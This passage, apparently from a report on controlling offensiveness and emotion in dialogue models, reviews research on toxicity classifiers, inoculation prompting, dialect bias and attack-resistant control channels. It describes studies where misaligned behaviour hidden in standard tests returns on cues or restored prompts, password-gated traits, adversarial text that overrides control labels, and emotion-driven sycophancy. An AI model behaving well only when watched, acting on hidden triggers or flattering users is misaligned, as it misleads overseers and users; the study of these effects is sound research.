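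Drift can also look like miscalibration. If a model learned from 2020 scores and a tester measures its output with the scorer's 2023 version, its "toxicity: 0.6" lines will tend to score below 0.6 even if the model has learned its training data perfectly. A label-swap test is safer because the tester can score both batches on the same day with the same version. The absolute scores may still be misleading, but drift can't cause a difference between the two labels' scores.

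Pozzobon and colleagues recommend dating every score, publishing the generated text and rescoring a fixed set of sentences whenever a new model is added to a comparison. Rescoring with Perspective won't be possible after 31 December 2026, when the service shuts down, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped handling new access requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says there is now less demand for a standalone service.

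Nothing has replaced Perspective as a common standard. Hartmann and colleagues consider several alternatives. Detoxify is free to download but uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and its model name always points to the latest version, so its scores could drift in the same way. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, let the user define harm in a prompt. That suits a robot with its own standard for teasing, but studies that use different prompts measure different things.

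Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to compare new classifiers with Perspective, but they can't use it to score a new model's replies. Comparing those replies with ones from an older study requires the older study's original text and a classifier that can score both.

### Emotion classifiers and language-model judges

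Researchers often build emotion classifiers with ISEAR, a collection of 7,666 accounts of emotional events, each labelled with the emotion the writer felt during the event. A calm account of meeting a snake can therefore carry the label "fear". A classifier trained on these labels may recognise frightening events better than frightened wording, and so give a high score to a robot that invents a reason to be upset.

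Human ratings and classifier scores also differ because Diallo and colleagues' classifier divides a total of 1 among its emotions. Text that is equally angry and disgusted gets at most 0.5 for each, while a person can rate both as intense. When the researchers steered text towards anger, readers' ratings for disgust and sadness rose too. The classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell. Readers also found the unsteered texts fairly cheerful, while the classifier scored them near zero for joy. A classifier score is better evidence that the tone has changed than of how strong the tone is.

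Language models can also act as judges, with a written prompt in place of special training. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, compared several with experts' labels on 491 web pages:

| Scorer | F1 for toxic pages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the researchers' prompt | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, same prompt | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, same prompt | 0.35 |
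| A version of DeepSeek's R1, same prompt | 0.06 |

The R1 version found only 3% of the toxic pages. The researchers had refined the prompt on GPT-4o, so unsurprisingly it worked best with that model. GPT-4o had also selected the candidate pages, so any harmful pages it missed then were not in the test. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, changing the model while keeping the same prompt can alter the scores more than retraining altered Perspective's.

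### When the grader also wrote the labels

Mendu and colleagues then used GPT-4o and their prompt to label 3 million web pages, and trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on 253,000 of them. HarmFormer scored 0.85 on its test set, but the same prompt had labelled that set too, so the score measures how well HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels. If, for example, a classifier agrees with the prompt 90% of the time and the prompt agrees with people 85% of the time, then for yes-or-no labels the classifier could agree with people anywhere from 75% to 95% of the time. The researchers found that HarmFormer had picked up the prompt's tendency to mislabel news reports about hateful acts as hateful text. HarmFormer also beat Perspective and Llama Guard on a separate set of labels from OpenAI, which is evidence for it that doesn't depend on the prompt's labels.

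The same circle can make a control signal look better than it is. Imagine a classifier that recognises open insults but misses sneers such as "Take your time, Portugal isn't going anywhere." A developer uses it to label training lines, then asks the finished model for inoffensive replies (the numbers are invented):

| In 100 replies | Open insults | Sneers | Flagged by the classifier | Offensive to people |
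|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| "Inoffensive" | 2 | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Offensive replies fall by 90% according to the classifier, but people would find only a third fewer. The model still produces sneers because its training data labeled them inoffensive. Hartmann and colleagues find this circularity in much of the field. For example, Perspective supplied the labels for DExperts, a method for guiding a model's decoding, and also scored its output.

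A separate scorer helps if it makes different mistakes. Kim's emotion training passed such a check with a second scoring model. But two separate classifiers may have learned from the same comments. Detoxify would be a weak test of a model trained on Perspective's labels, because Detoxify and Perspective both follow Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Having the dialogue model judge its own output is also risky, although when Diallo and colleagues had a model rate how comprehensible its own texts were, its ratings fell at about the same steering strength as people's did.

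Human raters can provide an independent check on the classifier, provided they also see lines that it passed. Checking only flagged lines reveals false alarms but not the offensive lines that the classifier missed. If people read 200 randomly chosen lines that the classifier passed and find none offensive, the true rate among such lines is probably below about 1.5%. Each label needs a sample this large, because a classifier that works well on excited lines may miss much of the rudeness in impatient ones.

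## Why safety properties are hard to control with a label

Solving these measurement problems would not guarantee a safe robot. Even if an offensiveness score in the input reliably changes how offensive players find the replies, someone can set it too high or leave it out, and a player's messages may influence the robot more than the score does.

### A setting that also goes up

A model that has learned from labelled examples what an offensiveness rating of 5 looks like can usually write a reply at that level on request. Dong and colleagues defend the toxicity setting in SteerLM as useful for game characters, whose manner should depend on the situation, and for red-teaming, in which developers attack their own system to find its weaknesses. A villain who is always polite to the player would be badly written, and developers need realistic insults to test a safety filter.

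They also warn that malicious users might exploit the setting. They propose letting users control only some of the attributes, with access to the others for users who can show an acceptable use. In general, they would rather give developers explicit control over a model's values than impose fixed ones.

Restricting the setting can work when a company runs the model on its own servers and its software writes the scores, but not once people can download the model, as they can with the smaller SteerLM. The setting probably adds little danger in that case, since anyone with a downloaded model can also fine-tune it or steer it towards toxic text, as Gurgurov and colleagues did.

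The person who sets the score also isn't always the person who reads the reply. A player who asks for a ruder robot has agreed to some teasing, but a classmate who is sent an insult that someone requested from a chatbot hasn't. A reasonable rule for the map game would be that the developer sets a maximum score and each player can choose any score up to it.

### What the model does with no label

Training on labelled dialogue also affects what the model does when the label is missing. If the damp-sock line is in the training data with the label "offensiveness: 4", the developer hopes the model will say such things only when the label is 4, but the model might also learn to say them in general.

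Inoculation prompting, a training method, depends on the first outcome. The developer asks for the unwanted trait in the input during training, then leaves the request out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish examples began with that sentence, the finished model reliably answered in French.

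Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence works by making the Spanish less surprising. Training corrects a model's wrong predictions, so it changes the model less if the model already predicts Spanish. The mutual-information argument doesn't apply to the first test, because a sentence that is the same in every example can't help distinguish them. The effect depends on what the model already associated with the sentence. This fits the researchers' tests with insecure code, where an irrelevant string of characters had no protective effect.

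Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a problem closer to the robot's. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit, adding an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" only during training. Four of the five instructions led to replies that were less harassing than those produced by ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at run time. Instructions that drew out toxic replies more strongly before training tended to work better afterwards (correlation 0.69).

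The wording can matter a lot. Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work. In a test of whether a model would agree with wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

Nyberg and colleagues kept offensive lines in their training data. Scoring each of those lines accurately might have reduced their effect on the robot's default manner.

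The rest of the training text also shapes the model's default behavior. Maini and colleagues tested their models before any safety training. The ordinary model complied with 44% of harmful prompts, and the version trained with warning tags complied with 11%. The second model's training text also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the tags.

### Traits that return with a cue

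A model that behaves well without the label may still have the trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. This training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can try to prevent it by mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, or using inoculation prompting. All three made models look much better in standard tests, but bad behaviour returned when the input resembled the training data.

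In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

A behavior suppressed by inoculation prompting can return when the inoculation prompt is used again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the model its name in the answer format used in those examples. After ordinary training, it said "Hitler" 31% of the time. After inoculation, most of the trained models almost never did, but they did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored.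 Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt triggered the behavior only when the input was very close to it.

A label such as "not provocative" contains the word it is meant to negate, so a tester should test negated labels as well as leaving the label out.

Training on the model's own replies can help. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to 11.6% of questions under the restored prompt after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had any visible effect. The same change helped Qwen3-32B only a little.

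### Clean examples, new tokens and passwords

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that a model can't learn directly how to behave without the label if every training example has one. They paired examples free of the unwanted trait, which made up 5% of the data, with varied prompts that didn't ask for the trait. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

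They tested this on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, with unwanted traits ranging from writing in capitals to giving dangerous medical advice. Without the label, the unwanted trait appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation in all six cases, but still more often on average than in a model trained only on clean examples. Sorting bad examples in with the clean ones by mistake brought the trait back, while the opposite mistake did little harm.

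The researchers also weakened the label by replacing up to half of the bad replies under it with clean ones, and the trait became less common under the label roughly in proportion. This is useful for a trait that nobody wants, but it would weaken the top rating on an offensiveness scale for a game designer who needs a convincing villain. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes another remedy, which restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without that prompt.

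Misbehavior tied to a label can still appear without it, even if the label is made up. A made-up label might seem safer than an ordinary sentence, because normal conversation never contains it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter model a new token and used about 300 million tokens of documents to teach it that AI systems misbehave in the context this token marks. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token present. Without the token, 21% of its answers to similar questions were misaligned, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't learned from the documents. On broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%.

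Prompts that resembled the training prompts still brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token. The benefit also didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the risky advice and about as well on the broader tests, so the extra training for the new token isn't yet justified.

A secret label could also restrict who uses a setting. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show the unwanted trait only when the input contained both a request for it and a password. Some of the training examples that didn't show the trait included the request with no password or a wrong one. In all six cases, the models showed the trait much more with the correct password than with any of nine wrong passwords or three altered versions of the right one. A company could delete the password from unauthorized users'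 messages. This would stop those users from triggering the trait with the password, but someone who can fine-tune the model could bring out the trait without it.

### Whose language sounds toxic

A label for low offensiveness can also suppress harmless language. Suppose a robot could make the same friendly remark in standard English or in a minority dialect, and the two versions are equally likely and equally harmless. A toxicity classifier gives the standard version a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and the dialect version only 0.3. By Bayes' rule, a model asked for an inoffensive remark uses the dialect 25% of the time instead of 50%. Classifier-free guidance with a strength of 3 cubes both chances, which reduces the dialect's share to below 4% without making the robot any less offensive.

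Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that several ways of making GPT-2's text less toxic also made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those that mention minority groups. Steering the model's activations with a toxicity classifier multiplied perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2.1 for tweets in the English associated with white Americans and by 4.3 for tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

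One study compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in white-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. With the strongest setting of a method that guides decoding, it was almost 400 times as high. Strong settings also worsen the model's predictions for other text, so the gap would probably be smaller in a system people would use.

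Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the original model's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the tweet was in African-American English. A player who speaks the dialect might have to switch to standard English to keep a robot that uses such a model on the subject.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A model conditionally trained on such labels would probably learn both biases, although the researchers didn't test this.

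*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) reports similar drawbacks in a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. The team filtered the training text, the model's output or both. The strictest training filter kept only 22% of the documents. Human raters confirmed that toxicity fell, but the models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong filtering, raters also disagreed more often with the classifier about output it still scored as toxic, so reducing the score further might have removed mostly harmless text.

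Neither study shows that this problem is unavoidable. A developer could ask people who speak a dialect to rate lines written in it, and run the label-swap test with the same request in several dialects. Both studies used models that are tiny by 2026 standards. A larger model may handle dialects much better, but it may also learn any bias in its labels more accurately.

### When the conversation outweighs the label

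A label may be only a few words in an input of several thousand, and other parts of the input can override it. Sometimes this happens by accident, as when a requested style fades during a long chat, but users can also override a label on purpose by writing text to counter it. Castillo and colleagues tried to make the control signal harder to override by keeping it separate from the text.

Mancelle-3B has an encoder that reads a list of features that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have, chosen from a vocabulary of 844. A decoder writes the text using the encoder's output. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the user's words can't change how the encoder processes the features. The model's developers also spliced training documents together to make the text less predictable from what came before, which made the features more useful for predicting it. An operator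 can set the features from example texts or with a one-sentence description. Otherwise the model predicts suitable features itself.

The main comparison measured how strongly a requested concept appeared in the replies, with and without contrary text in the input. Castillo and colleagues generated the contrary text in two ways, by a search and by training another model to write it. They fine-tuned Pythia, an ordinary model of similar size, to follow either written instructions or a SteerLM-style list of features and levels:

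| Control signal | Score kept under text from the search | Concepts removed by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, trained on written instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, trained on SteerLM-style lists | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Plain instructions to two other models, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, kept only 26% and 19% of their effect when text from the search was added. Training a model to follow a control signal may therefore give some protection even when the signal is part of the text, although the underlying models also differed. In a harsher test that altered the input numerically instead of adding words, both versions of Pythia kept only 33% to 42% of their scores, while Mancelle-3B kept at least 81%.

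The separate channel wasn't better in every respect. When no text contradicted the requested concepts, the instruction-trained Pythia expressed them more strongly than Mancelle-3B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mancelle-3B scored 35.0%, Pythia 38.6% and Qwen2.5 57.0%, though Qwen2.5 was trained on more than 20 times as much text. Producing the feature labels took only 5% to 10% of the computing budget because the researchers reused a small dataset many times. Labelling enough text to train in a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

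The separate channel also did better in a comparison of smaller models that used the same data and recipe. After the various attacks, the version with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, and the best ordinary version scored at most 0.83. The ordinary model apparently had no control signals during pretraining, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the channel from that of early labels, which Korbak and colleagues had already found useful.

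Interventions that changed the model's internal activity, however, weakened the channel's control about as much as they weakened control in ordinary models. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the conversation, so contrary text might still affect the channel indirectly. The attacks covered 50 concepts from a general benchmark, so it's unclear how well the channel would keep a robot at a particular level of offensiveness.

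### Moods that change more than tone

Emotion can enter a conversation through the user's message, through a label that sets the model's tone, or through steering inside the model. These may have different effects, so a study of upset users doesn't show what happens when the model is made to sound upset.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added an emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before the test question in the user's message. They measured accuracy on six tests ranging from school mathematics to social reasoning. Most changes in accuracy were small, and no emotion consistently helped or hurt. On the mathematics test, DeepSeek got 95.0% right without an emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one. Stronger wording, such as "extremely angry", made little further difference. Results varied most on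 questions about social situations, where a speaker's mood is more likely to seem relevant.

An average near zero could hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. On all five tests, it did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions. But that average includes the worst emotion for each test, so it's easy to beat.

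Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, also changed the user's message, but looked mainly at sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. They asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional remark. The same model then judged which of the two replies was more positive. A score above 0.5 means that the remark made the feedback more positive:

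| Remark | Written by | Arguments | Mathematics | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Model | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Encouraging | People | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Joyful | Model | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Joyful | People | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Insecure | Model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Insecure | People | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotion increases sycophancy. The results for remarks written by the model support this, but encouragement written by people had little effect on feedback about arguments and mathematics and made feedback on poems less positive. Insecure remarks produced the largest shifts, which were in the opposite direction. The measure of sycophancy is also imprecise, because a cheerful reply to a cheerful message isn't necessarily flattery. GPT-4o mini both wrote most of the remarks and judged the replies, and the researchers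 ran no significance tests. No emotion changed accuracy on factual questions by much more than 2%.

Asking the model to express a mood can affect the facts more directly, as in Sahler and Jentzsch's sad reply about table salt and Diallo and colleagues' angry story about a 1980s family. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

A robot labeled "excited and encouraging" might agree with a player's mistakes. To check, a tester could have the player say "Portugal borders France, doesn't it?" under every affect label and with no label, and count how often the robot agrees. The tester should repeat this with a calm player and an upset one, because the effects of the label and the player's mood may add up.

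### One reply in a hundred

An offensiveness label that works 99% of the time sounds reliable, but over a million replies it fails 10,000 times. If failures are independent, the chance that a conversation with $n$ replies contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 18% for 20 replies and 63% for 100. Failures could also cluster. If they all fall in 1% of conversations, most players never see one, but the unlucky few get a robot that insults them in every line. The average is the same in both cases. It also counts a tactless joke and an apparent death threat as one failure each.

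Welbl and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation. They generated 25 short continuations of each prompt and recorded how often a classifier found at least one of them toxic. For prompts that were already toxic, this happened 87% of the time with the ordinary model and 8% with the strictest filters on training text and output. If every prompt carries the same risk $p$ per continuation, the filtered model satisfies

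$$1 - (1-p)^{25} = 0.08$$

and $p$ is about 0.33%, or 3,300 toxic continuations in a million. If some prompts are riskier than others, the average rate is even higher.

Rare cues are especially easy to miss. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand mentions fishing, and that the model gives one harmful reply in 9% of those. That is 90 harmful replies per million conversations. A test of 1,000 random conversations would find no harmful replies 91% of the time.

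When testers find no failures in $N$ random replies, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. To show that fewer than one reply in 10,000 is offensive, they need about 30,000 replies with no failures. Collecting five offensiveness ratings for each reply would cost about $4,500 per label at the robot study's rates, and the result would hold only for conversations like those in the test. Testers can find failures more cheaply by trying provocative messages, different dialects and cues from the training data, but this doesn't show how often failures occur in normal use.

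Checking every reply with a separate classifier reduces the number of offensive replies that reach players. A classifier that catches 90% of them would cut 10,000 to 1,000. If it also blocks 2% of the harmless replies, the robot loses about 19,800 of those. The 90% rate also has to hold for the offensive replies that the model writes despite the label. If the same classifier supplied the training labels, it will probably do worse on these, because it will miss the same kinds of sneers that it missed when labeling.
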